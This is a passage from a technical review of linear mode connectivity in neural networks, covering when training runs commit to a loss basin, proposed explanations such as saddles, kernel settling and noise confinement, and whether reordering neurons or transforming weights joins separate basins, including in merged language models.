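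Earlier experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues agree with these results and show that the effects of optimizer, depth and learning rate on stability depend strongly on one another. They trained linear networks on MNIST. Like the two-weight example, these networks only multiply their inputs by one set of weights after another. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, even an eight-layer network had a test-error barrier of only 0.06 percentage points between copies with different noise. With Adam, a four-layer network had a barrier of 48 points at a learning rate of 0.005 and just 0.07 points at 0.001, but an eight-layer network had a barrier of 74 points even at the lower rate.

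The evidence on batch size and weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step) is contradictory. In the main text of their paper and on their conference poster, Kwok and colleagues report that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both. Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither made much difference in their small networks. Larger batches probably help in many cases, since they make each gradient less noisy, but the effect of weight decay remains unclear.

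Combining the wide, shallow network with the long warm-up improved stability further, but changes at initialization still produced barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that instability near initialization is universal, which seems too strong a claim about neural networks in general. LeNet on MNIST was stable to ordinary SGD noise from the start, as was the simplest network that Altıntaş and colleagues studied, and a single change of similar size should disturb them even less. The conclusion is better supported for residual networks on CIFAR-10, where no combination of settings that Kwok and colleagues tried removed the barriers.

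*What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) had earlier varied many of the same ingredients, but it measured loss along the line from the start to the end of a single run. For a ResNet-18 without weight decay, the loss on this line rose to a barrier in some runs and fell steadily in others. With a little weight decay it always fell steadily, and with the amount that gave the best accuracy it stayed flat until close to the end. Deeper networks tended to have higher barriers when only one block of layers moved along the line. These results show that the training recipe shapes the landscape around a run, and they match the later findings on depth. But they are weak evidence about commitment, because a barrier between a network and its starting point does not show where a second copy would have ended up.

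### Changing the data instead of the noise

The experiments so far change either the order of the data or the weights. A developer is more likely to change which examples the network learns from. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, by Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, tests the effect of such a change by dividing a training set into two non-overlapping halves. Two copies of a network start from the same weights, and each trains on a different half. In the basic version, both halves have the same mix of classes and the classes appear in the same order, so only the images themselves differ.

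With batches of 32 images, this was enough to separate every kind of network except those with one hidden layer. The deeper networks had a barrier between the copies, a large drop in accuracy halfway, or both. Hepburn and colleagues treat the difference in data as another source of gradient noise, and use an existing formula for the scale of such noise:

g = ε(N/B − 1),

where ε is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. For half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images) and a learning rate of 0.001, g is about 0.78 with batches of 32 and 0.05 with batches of 512. The formula predicts that larger batches and lower learning rates should both help. For residual networks that trained on halves of MNIST, the barrier did shrink in both cases, until the copies were linearly connected.

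When one half of the training data had mostly the first five classes and the other mostly the last five, residual networks ended up with a loss barrier between them, even under settings that had kept them connected on balanced halves. An 11-layer VGG network remained stable, but deeper VGG networks did not. Averaging away the noise from individual images presumably cannot help much here, because the two halves consistently push the networks in different directions.

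Data shifts also make the loss barrier less reliable. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies on satellite images taken in different bands of light and found almost no barrier in test loss, yet networks with weights between theirs scored up to 15% lower on a measure of accuracy. In another case, networks with three hidden layers had no barrier in test loss because both copies had overfitted and mixing their weights partly offset the damage to the loss, but accuracy still fell by about 16%.

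These copies receive different data throughout training, so the experiment cannot show when the difference has its effect. They also minimize different losses, which could separate them even if the network did not amplify small differences. To find out how late a change of data can still move a network to another basin, one would need to train copies on the same data up to step k and on different halves after that.

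## Why does the outcome become fixed so early?

There is no complete explanation yet. The main proposals are compatible, since some address why tiny differences matter so much at the start and others why copies can later drift far apart without a barrier forming between them. None can yet predict that ResNet-20 commits after about 2,000 steps instead of 200 or 20,000.

### Leaving a saddle

The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how a run can commit when it has learned almost nothing. Its loss, (ab − 1)², has a saddle at (0, 0). The surface is level at that point, slopes down if a and b move together, and slopes up if they move in opposite directions. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

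da/dt = 2b(1 − ab) and db/dt = 2a(1 − ab).

Adding and subtracting these gives

d(a + b)/dt = 2(a + b)(1 − ab)

d(a − b)/dt = −2(a − b)(1 − ab).

As long as ab is below 1, the sum a + b moves away from zero at a rate proportional to its size, while the difference a − b shrinks. The sum cannot change sign, because its rate of change is zero when the sum is zero. A run therefore ends on the branch containing (1, 1) if the sum starts positive, and on the branch containing (−1, −1) if it starts negative. A run that starts exactly on the dividing line a + b = 0 converges to the saddle. *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) proves a more general version of this result for linear networks with one hidden layer, and *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018) describes the same dividing line for a two-weight network with a different loss.

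The table follows a run from (0.03, −0.02) with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | a + b | a − b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.005 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.378 | 0.0006 | 0.930 |
| 30 | 1.610 | 0.0001 | 0.124 |
| 40 | 1.996 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

In the first 20 steps the loss falls by only 7%, but a + b grows nearly fortyfold. To send the run to the other branch, a disturbance has to push a + b below zero, so it must be larger than the current value of a + b. A single disturbance that lowers a + b by 0.05 changes the outcome only if it comes in the first eight steps, during which the loss drops by less than 1%.

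The result is similar if every step also adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a + b. Two copies made at the start then end on different branches about 38% of the time. For copies of the run in the table, this falls to 9% if they are made at step 5 and to about one pair in 25,000 if they are made at step 10. Noise in the first few steps matters most because it has the longest time to grow. The example therefore behaves like the real networks in the experiments, which commit while the loss is still high and can absorb larger disturbances as training continues.

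The added noise is a simplification. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that when all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero for every example, not only on average, so random batches produce no noise there. In the two-weight network, a different batch changes only the factor by which a + b grows, and small steps can never flip the sign of a + b. A sign flip becomes possible with a second input, as in the network f(x) = b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), where x₂ is unrelated to the right answer. In any one batch, x₂ will still correlate with the answer by chance, which moves b by an amount proportional to a₂ and can push a₁ + b across zero.

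The same equations explain why runs on one branch finish close together. With very small steps, (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b² stays constant throughout training. A run that starts at (0.03, −0.02) has a² − b² = 0.0005, so it has to finish with a and b almost equal, very close to (1, 1). It cannot reach (2, 0.5), where a² − b² is 3.75, even though that solution is just as good. Runs that start near zero on the same side are therefore linearly connected, although some other pairs of solutions on the same branch have high barriers between them.

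*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that random steps of finite size can erase structure from the starting weights that very small steps would preserve. In the example, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks a² − b² by about 4% per step near the saddle, which only brings the solutions closer together. A step could also flip the sign of a + b, but only if ab were above 6, and the run in the table never comes close to that.

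Larger networks pass more than one saddle during training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes a small example where training starts from tiny weights and makes three jumps, pausing at two further saddles before it reaches the global minimum. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent leaves a saddle along an optimal escape path from almost every nearby starting point. If noise can determine which side a run takes at each saddle, the outcome becomes fixed in stages.

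*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes another source of such choices. Neurons in the same layer start out interchangeable and can then specialize. Which neuron takes which role is arbitrary, like the choice between the two branches. If this were the full explanation, reordering the neurons should remove the barriers between copies, but Kwok and colleagues found that it did not reduce them at all.

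### Ridges of different heights

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome in ResNet-20 as becoming fixed in something like a series of steps. It compares training to descending a mountainside with ridges at many heights. Copies of the network that separate near the top can end up on opposite sides of a high ridge, while copies that separate lower down can be divided only by low ridges.

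To check this, they copied the network at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and measured the training error along the line between the copies' weights throughout training. For copies made at epoch 0, the error was high along a wide stretch of the line from early on and stayed high. Copies made at epoch 1 or 2 first descended together, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge of error appeared between them and stayed. Copies made at epoch 15 had only a small bump in error between them. Copies that separated earlier also had a larger angle between them.

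Singh and colleagues also estimate the height of the final barrier from the two endpoints alone. If Δ is the difference between the endpoints' weights and both have roughly the same curvature matrix H, the estimate halfway along the line is

barrier ≈ ⅛ ΔᵀHΔ.

The barrier is therefore higher when the copies are further apart in directions where the loss curves steeply. Singh and colleagues found that these estimates were roughly the right size for ResNet-20, which is surprising because the formula strictly holds only for small distances. For the two-weight solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the formula gives 1.27, four times the true barrier of 0.316. It also gives four times the true barrier for the one-dimensional loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², which Singh and colleagues use to illustrate how barriers arise.

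In some networks, the distance between two trained copies is a poor predictor of the barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that barriers rose consistently with distance in their image classifiers, but had little or no relation to it in fine-tuned language models. This fits a formula in which the barrier depends on direction as well as distance. However, the formula applies to copies that are already trained, so it does not explain why copies that share only a few epochs of training end up with low barriers between them.

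A more basic weakness of the saddle account is that much of the theory assumes starting weights very close to zero, while engineers normally use larger ones. The theory also predicts that small differences grow exponentially near the saddle, but in ResNet-20 such growth can have lasted only briefly, if at all. Current evidence better supports the saddle as an example of how early commitment can happen than as an explanation of what happens in ResNet-20.

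### A kernel that settles

Another proposal concerns how the network learns from each example. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a network with one output, it is

κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how the output at x changes with each weight. If κ is large for two photographs, learning from one strongly affects the prediction for the other. In the two-weight network, ∇f(x) = (bx, ax), so κ(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′.

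A barrier can form between two copies only if the gradients ∇f(x) change somewhere between them. Suppose the gradients stopped changing from step k onwards. The output would then depend linearly on the weights, so averaging two copies' weights would average their outputs exactly. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, the loss of the averaged network would never be higher than the average of the two copies' losses. There could then be no barrier between any two copies, however far apart they had moved.

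Fort and colleagues measured how much the kernel's shape, ignoring its overall scale, changed over intervals of 0.4 epochs during training. In ResNet-20, the kernel changed very fast at first, then slowed over the same two or three epochs in which the barrier between copies disappeared. After that, it kept changing at a low rate that was clearly above zero.

They also tested the linear approximation directly by training the network normally up to some epoch, then replacing it with its linear approximation and training only that. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the error from switching at initialization. But the approximation matched ordinary training only if the switch came after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs. So when the network commits to a basin, training has already adapted its kernel a lot to the data, but much of the adaptation is still to come.

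Part of that remaining gap comes from the learning rate. When Fort and colleagues compared the linear approximation with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, ordinary training did better only if the switch came in the first few epochs, and this advantage disappeared when the barrier did. They also examined flat slices of parameter space through a parent network and two of its children. A linear approximation around one of the networks described the error across the slice fairly well when the children shared a basin, and poorly when they did not. This is probably the most direct evidence for the proposal because it concerns the region between the copies, not only the timing.

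In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the kernel and also tested the effect of a single disturbance. They changed the weights of a VGG-16 or ResNet-20 by 10⁻⁷ at one step and kept the rest of training identical. In VGG-16, the change led to a substantial barrier only if it came before about step 2,500, and the barrier appeared only after the run had passed that step. The path of the weights changed direction at about the same step. In ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500, and the kernel stopped changing rapidly at around the same time. They call this sensitivity to small early changes the "chaos effect".

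The VGG-16 result is hard to reconcile with Frankle and colleagues' finding that the same architecture was stable from step 1,000 even to continuing SGD noise, which should disturb a run more. Zhou and colleagues measured loss, while Frankle and colleagues measured error and allowed a margin of two percentage points. Their training recipes may also have differed, so the exact step should probably not be given much weight.

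Zhou and colleagues found that after the turning point, the kernel keeps changing but stays within a limited range. Training is therefore not in what theorists call the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed and the network learns as if it were linear. They measured the kernel's distance from its state at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and each time the distance rose for a while and then stopped rising. They call this the "cone effect", because the kernel seems to move around inside a narrow cone. This movement is useful, since switching to the linear approximation later generally gave better test accuracy, even when the switch came well after step 2,000.

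The gradients keep changing after the network has committed, yet the loss stays flat along the lines between copies. This weakens the simple argument from linearity, though the argument may still hold approximately if the changes are small enough, or similar enough between copies. The proposal also predicts that wider networks should be more stable, because in theory their kernel changes less. This prediction has held up so far, and Kwok and colleagues suggest the smaller kernel change as a possible reason why their wide, shallow network was the hardest to disturb.

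The evidence remains a correlation, and the two-weight network shows that one event can occur without the other. Its kernel is always a multiple of xx′, so it never changes by Fort's measure, but runs still separate into two branches with a high barrier between them.

### Leading directions that stabilize first

A third proposal looks inside the weight matrices. One can write any matrix as a sum

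W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

which is its singular value decomposition. Each term picks out one pattern v in a layer's input and passes it on as a pattern u in the output, multiplied by a strength σ. The strengths are the singular values, and the patterns are the singular vectors. The terms with the largest strengths usually do most of the work.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked these terms in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a small language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew fastest, and their directions settled well before the end of training. Performance barely changed when the weaker half of the terms was deleted from every matrix except the last, but deleting the stronger half ruined it.

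The two-weight network suggests why strong terms grow faster. When a and b are nearly equal, their product p = ab follows dp/dt = 4p(1 − p), so a small product grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size. If the target slope is c instead of 1, the equation becomes dp/dt = 4p(c − p). Starting from p = 0.0001, a pattern with c = 1 gets halfway to its target in little more than half the time needed by one with c = 0.5. A network that has to learn many patterns therefore learns the strongest ones first.

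This links the proposal to saddles, since each jump from one saddle to the next can correspond to learning another pattern. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the link to networks with nonlinear units, where the first escape from a saddle favours low-rank weight matrices, which have only a few important terms.

Yunis then repeated the copying experiment and compared the copies' final weight matrices term by term. When the copies separated early, there was a barrier between them, and even their strongest terms agreed little. When they separated later, there was no barrier, and they shared a few of their strongest terms. Agreement in the weaker terms was close to zero in both cases.

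Two further experiments support the connection. In one, Yunis compared networks that had never shared any training but switched to the same data order at the same step. They had high barriers between them and no leading terms in common, so the architecture and data alone do not determine these terms. In the other, he added random disturbances to copies that would otherwise have been linearly connected. With larger disturbances, the shared terms disappeared as the barrier rose.

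The proposal explains how copies can be far apart even though the loss stays flat along the line between them. Suppose two matrices share a leading term with strength 10 and otherwise have nothing in common. Their average keeps the shared term at full strength and halves the rest, which matters little if the rest is weak. If the leading terms point in unrelated directions, the average contains both at strength 5. In a network of several purely multiplicative layers, a signal that depends on those terms would shrink by half at every layer. The distance between the copies is a poor guide to which case applies, because most of it can come from the weak terms.

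Yunis says this does not fully explain why linear mode connectivity occurs. The disturbance experiment changed both the leading terms and the barrier, so it cannot show that one causes the other. A more decisive test would disturb only the leading terms in some copies and only the weaker terms in others, with disturbances of equal size. There is also no good theory of why the leading directions settle when they do. Existing proofs for linear networks assume that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up, but Yunis found only weak and temporary alignment in most of the realistic networks.

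### Does the loss become convex at the moment of commitment?

One obvious explanation is that the network enters a bowl-shaped region early in training and stays there. An earlier chapter of the thesis, which Yunis and colleagues first published in 2022, both supports and complicates this explanation.

Yunis and colleagues found supporting evidence by training many copies of a network from the same step and evaluating random weighted averages of all their weights. If the copies had separated late enough, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy, while random changes to a copy's weights almost always raised the loss. The low-loss region therefore fills the space between the copies rather than only forming thin lines that connect them. With more than 300 copies of LeNet, they found no sign that the copies lay in a space of fewer dimensions. The copies also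 behaved differently, getting different training examples right.

But the researchers could not find a moment when the landscape became convex. They used two measures. The first compares the most negative curvature at the network's current position with the most positive. There was nearly always some negative curvature, but it was small throughout training. The second takes two possible next steps, computed from different batches, and checks whether the loss curves upwards on the line between them. The loss nearly always did, usually from well before copies became linearly connected. Neither measure changed noticeably when the copies became connected.

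Yunis and colleagues suggest that runs separate into different regions gradually, though they acknowledge that they may have sampled their measures too sparsely to see a transition. The measures could also have missed a transition because both describe the immediate surroundings of a single network, whereas a barrier depends on the landscape between two networks that have moved far apart. A run could pass a ridge that determines its basin without any unusual curvature at its own position. The result therefore counts against the idea that a network suddenly drops into a bowl, but much less against the other proposals.

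### Confinement by noise

The argument that SGD noise can confine a network even where the loss is flat rests mainly on evidence from curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. Di Carlo and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 several times and connected the trained networks using Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss in the middle of the paths was no higher than at the ends, and often lower. But the curvature was much higher in the middle, and it rose across all the directions they examined, not only the steepest one.

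They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the ends, where the landscape was flatter. In some places they did so even though the loss rose along the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which make SGD noisier. It was also stronger with Adam, and with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

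A small model explains the drift. Consider a particle in a valley of height

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The valley floor, x = 0, is perfectly level, and g(y) is the curvature of its sides at position y. Random noise of strength T shakes the particle in both directions. In the comparison with SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If x settles much faster than y, then at each y it fluctuates around zero with an average square of ⟨x²⟩ = T/g(y). The force along the valley is −∂V/∂y = −½g′(y)x², so its average is

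−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d ln g(y)/dy.

The particle therefore moves as if it were in an effective potential

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y),

and the noise pushes it towards places where the sides curve less. Di Carlo and colleagues print T ln g(y), because they leave out the factor of ½ when they compute the force. One can check the smaller value by adding up the particle's long-run probability over all x. The integral of exp(−g(y)x²/2T) is √(2πT/g(y)), so the chance of finding the particle at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), which equals exp(−V_eff(y)/T). The correction halves the force but leaves its direction and its dependence on T unchanged.

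With the corrected formula, the particle is half as likely to be in a stretch of valley where the sides curve four times as much. That is hardly a barrier in one direction, but the effect multiplies over directions. If 20 independent directions each curve four times as much in the middle of the path as at the ends, the particle is about a million times less likely to be in the middle. Curvature rose in all the directions that Di Carlo and colleagues examined, so a strong effect in a large network is plausible.

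If the floor is level, the noise strength T cancels out of these odds and affects only how fast the particle drifts. If the floor has height U(y), the probability is proportional to exp(−U(y)/T)/√g(y). Strong noise then makes a flat place more likely than a sharper one with lower loss, so a network can drift uphill.

Noise of this kind can keep solutions apart or bring them together, depending on where the loss is flat. In the two-weight network, the zero-loss solutions with positive weights form a valley along ab = 1. The curvature across it is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Constant noise would push both of the latter solutions towards the flatter point (1, 1), where there is no barrier between them.

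The path experiments have an important limitation as evidence about real training. Without regular correction back to the path, the networks left it, so the drift shows the effect of noise along one chosen path, not where training would take the networks without that correction. Many low-loss paths also connect any two networks, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may favour certain kinds. Still, curvature also rises along the straight lines between copies that shared early training, so the rise is probably not an artefact of how they built the curved paths.

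Confinement probably explains mainly why a network stays where it is, because the rise in curvature outweighs the rise in loss only between copies that separated late. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that in the first steps, when a run is easily disturbed, even a weak push from noise might tip it towards one basin, but they did not test this.

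## Are separate basins really different solutions?

The two-weight network has two solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), that compute the same function even though the barrier between them is 1. If most barriers in real networks were like this, early training would determine only how a network arranges its weights, and it would hardly matter which basin a run ended in. Conversely, two networks with no barrier between them could still give very different outputs on some inputs.

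### Reordering neurons

Larger networks have duplicate solutions mainly because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x).

Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight u, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its weight v. If u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the network computes |x|. If u = (−1, 1), the neurons are swapped and the network still computes |x|. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes both values of u zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Swapping the neurons of one network before averaging removes the barrier, because the two sets of weights are then identical.

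Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. To reorder a layer, one permutes the rows of its weight matrix and its biases, then permutes the columns of the next layer's matrix to match. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of reorderings at about 10^3498 for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Each reordering gives an equivalent version of the trained network, generally at a different point in parameter space.

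### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these duplicates account for nearly all the barriers. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, most solutions that SGD finds would lie in a single basin after a suitable reordering of their neurons.

They proved a version of this for untrained networks with one hidden layer. With the right reordering, the output of an interpolated network differs from the interpolated outputs by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the width and d is the number of inputs. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving this bound would require multiplying the width by about 2^1572, so the bound is of little use for networks of practical size. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) shows that trained networks with one hidden layer are also linearly connected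 after reordering if they are wide enough.

Testing the conjecture directly is hard because even 16 neurons have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. Entezari and colleagues instead compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier changed in much the same way with width, depth and dataset. But as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, this would also happen if solutions fell into many groups that no reordering could bring together. The comparison therefore shows only that reordering can produce barriers of the observed size.

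### Matching algorithms

Ainsworth and colleagues used three methods to find the reorderings. Activation matching runs the same data through both networks and pairs neurons that respond alike. Weight matching uses no data and pairs neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar. The best order for one layer depends on the order of neighbouring layers, which makes the full problem intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. The third method starts from the weight-matching solution and searches for a reordering that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but required much more computation.

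All three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20s of ordinary width, but the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and eventually reached zero. This was the first barrier-free connection between independently trained residual networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

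Ainsworth and colleagues also list several cases in which the methods failed, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and ConvNeXt, a design with unusually few permutation symmetries. They also constructed two tiny networks for which none of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier. These networks show that the conjecture cannot hold for every pair of good solutions, but they do not refute it, because SGD did not produce them. Increasing width may not lower the barrier steadily. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds, in a theoretical analysis of networks with one hidden layer, that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

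Networks that can be connected in pairs may also not all share a single basin. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish weak from strong connectivity. Under weak connectivity, each pair of networks can be connected by some reordering, but a network may need a different order for each partner. Under strong connectivity, each network has one order that connects it to all the others at once. A single basin requires strong connectivity. They describe the evidence for this as scant, although barriers among three networks did shrink as the networks became wider.

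Sharma and colleagues also found that a neuron reordering computed for one pair of trained networks aligns the two runs at earlier points in training. The same reordering aligns other networks from the first network's basin with the second network. So a reordering can map one whole basin onto another, and where it does, the choice of basin is partly an arbitrary choice of neuron order.

### Attention layers and language models

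Reordering is only one of the ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, pass information between words through attention layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head scores how relevant one word is to another as

score = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ,

where x and y are lists of numbers that represent the two words, and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. One can therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and cancel the effect by multiplying W_K by the inverse of Mᵀ. The two-weight network is the smallest example of this. Multiplying a by four and dividing b by four turns (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), which removes the barrier between them.

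Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how these symmetries depend on the way a transformer represents word order. Adding position information to the input, as the original transformer did, leaves all of them intact. Many recent models instead use rotary encoding, which puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance between the words. M must then commute with every such rotation, which leaves 64 free numbers in M instead of 4,096 for a head of size 64. The rotations don't restrict the second pair of matrices in each head, which determines what information the head passes on. In the experiments, the type of encoding strongly affected whether Tran and colleagues could connect two transformers.

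In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied a broad set of such transformations to publicly available language models. Most of their pairs came from Pythia, a family of models for research on training. In each Pythia pair, one model had trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of it without duplicate documents. They also joined two 1.8-billion-parameter models that had trained on different collections, and two versions of OLMo-7B, an openly documented model.

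The procedure first used weight matching to reorder the attention heads and the neurons in the layers between them. It then kept that order fixed and learned the remaining transformations by gradient descent. These included the matrices inside the attention heads, and a rotation and rescaling of the internal representation that all layers share. Each step picked a random point on the line between the two models, measured the loss there on text from Wikipedia, and adjusted the transformations of both models to lower it.

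| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Different text collections, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These barriers are differences in loss, and the exponential of the loss is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words among which a model is choosing. For the 1-billion-parameter pair, the perplexity at the worst point on the line was about 100 times that of the two models before alignment and about 1.26 times after. Li and Shen used only transformations that preserve a model's function exactly, and the perplexity of each endpoint changed by less than 2%, presumably because of rounding. Most of the original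 barrier therefore came from different ways of writing down the weights, not from differences in what the models had learned.

However, "near-zero" understates the barriers that remain. The two 6.9-billion-parameter models have perplexities of about 13. Perplexity drops to about 9.8 a tenth of the way along the line from either end, then rises to 15.7 in the middle. Li and Shen fitted the transformations to Wikipedia text, so the interpolated networks have in effect adapted to that text while the endpoints have not. The barrier is 0.48 when measured from the two low points, compared with 0.18 from the endpoints. For the 70-million-parameter pair, which has the smallest barrier in the table, the same change raises the barrier from 0.06 to about 0.45.

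The interpolated models also did much worse on other tasks. For the 1-billion-parameter pair, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 84% for an original model to 64% for the aligned interpolated model, and on another set it fell from 57% to 37%. Interpolated models without alignment scored 36% and 29%. So the aligned models are close to sharing a basin for Wikipedia text, but not for every task. More training data for the transformations might narrow this gap, as Li and Shen suggest, but some of it may reflect real differences between the models.

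### Does reordering explain early commitment?

The single-basin conjecture concerns networks with different random starting weights, whose neurons aren't expected to line up, whereas the copies in the early-commitment experiments start with their neurons aligned. Neurons could still exchange roles during the unstable early phase, but when Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to their trained copies, it did not lower the barriers at all.

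They treat the barrier after matching only as an upper bound and acknowledge that a better method might succeed, though they think success is unlikely. Weight matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks with different starting weights, even when other methods do better, so they take its complete failure here as a sign that the copies differ in function.

Li and Shen's results weaken this argument. Weight matching left the barrier between two small image transformers unchanged at 6.58, and the learned transformations then cut it to 1.11. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia pair, weight matching raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65, and the learned transformations then reduced it to 0.37. So a complete failure of weight matching doesn't rule out that two networks are nearly equivalent. The comparison with Kwok's networks isn't exact, though, because the improvement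 came from continuous symmetries that transformers have and ResNet-20 mostly lacks.

One successful reordering proves that two networks can be connected, but a failed search is only weak evidence that they can't, because there are so many candidates that a poor algorithm may miss one that works. Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and gradually settles on good ones, to look for reorderings between VGG networks and between ResNets. The search failed even when both networks were reordered copies of the same network, which guarantees that a perfect reordering exists. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width, and Sharma and colleagues do not count a failed search as evidence either way.

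Better evidence comes from measurements that do not depend on neuron order, so they require no search. Kwok and colleagues used Angular CKA, which compares the patterns of similarity between images in a late layer when two networks are given the same images, and expresses the difference as an angle between 0 and π/2. The angle would be zero if the copies differed only in neuron order, but it was larger for copies with higher barriers between them, and it grew when the weights were disturbed earlier or more strongly.

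Predicted labels do not depend on neuron order either, so Fort and colleagues' finding that copies in different basins disagreed more often on test images is also evidence of a real difference in function. However, Frankle and colleagues' count of such disagreements for unpruned networks did not vary with the barrier. On balance, copies from one start that are separated by a barrier probably do differ somewhat in function, but the size of the difference is less clear and cannot be inferred from a high barrier alone.

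The same question arises for language models fine-tuned from one set of pretrained weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), which found separate basins among fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT, reports finding no reordering of neurons to apply. This is plausible, because neurons that have established roles after pretraining are unlikely to trade places. But as with any failed search, a suitable reordering may still exist, and the study's stronger evidence is about how the models behave.

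### Differences inside one basin

Two networks with no barrier between them can still compute different functions. In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) found groups of network copies whose weighted averages had low loss, and also compared the copies' predictions. All the copies in a group shared only a small number of correct predictions, even when each copy had high accuracy. Different groups shared even fewer.

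This measure makes the differences look larger than they are for any one pair. If ten networks are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all ten are right on only 35% of examples. Adding another network can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. So if the comparison between groups includes every copy from both, its lower count is unsurprising. The result still shows that the copies make different mistakes, because copies with identical predictions would share all their correct answers.

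Angular CKA leads to the same conclusion for pairs of networks. Kwok and colleagues note that the angle is above zero even between linearly connected networks, and suggest this is because such networks can differ on individual examples.

A stricter definition of a basin would not remove these differences. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* defines a convex basin as a set of networks where the loss does not rise much on the line between any two of them or at weighted averages of three or more. The groups of copies that Yunis and colleagues studied largely meet this requirement.

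Solutions in the same basin can differ greatly, as a simple linear model shows. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are two cues that always agree in training, so x₁ = x₂, and the target is their shared value. The training loss is then proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The solution (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) relies entirely on the first cue, and (0, 1) relies entirely on the second. Every model on the straight line between them has zero training loss, so the two solutions share a basin. Yet on the input (1, −1), where the cues disagree, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

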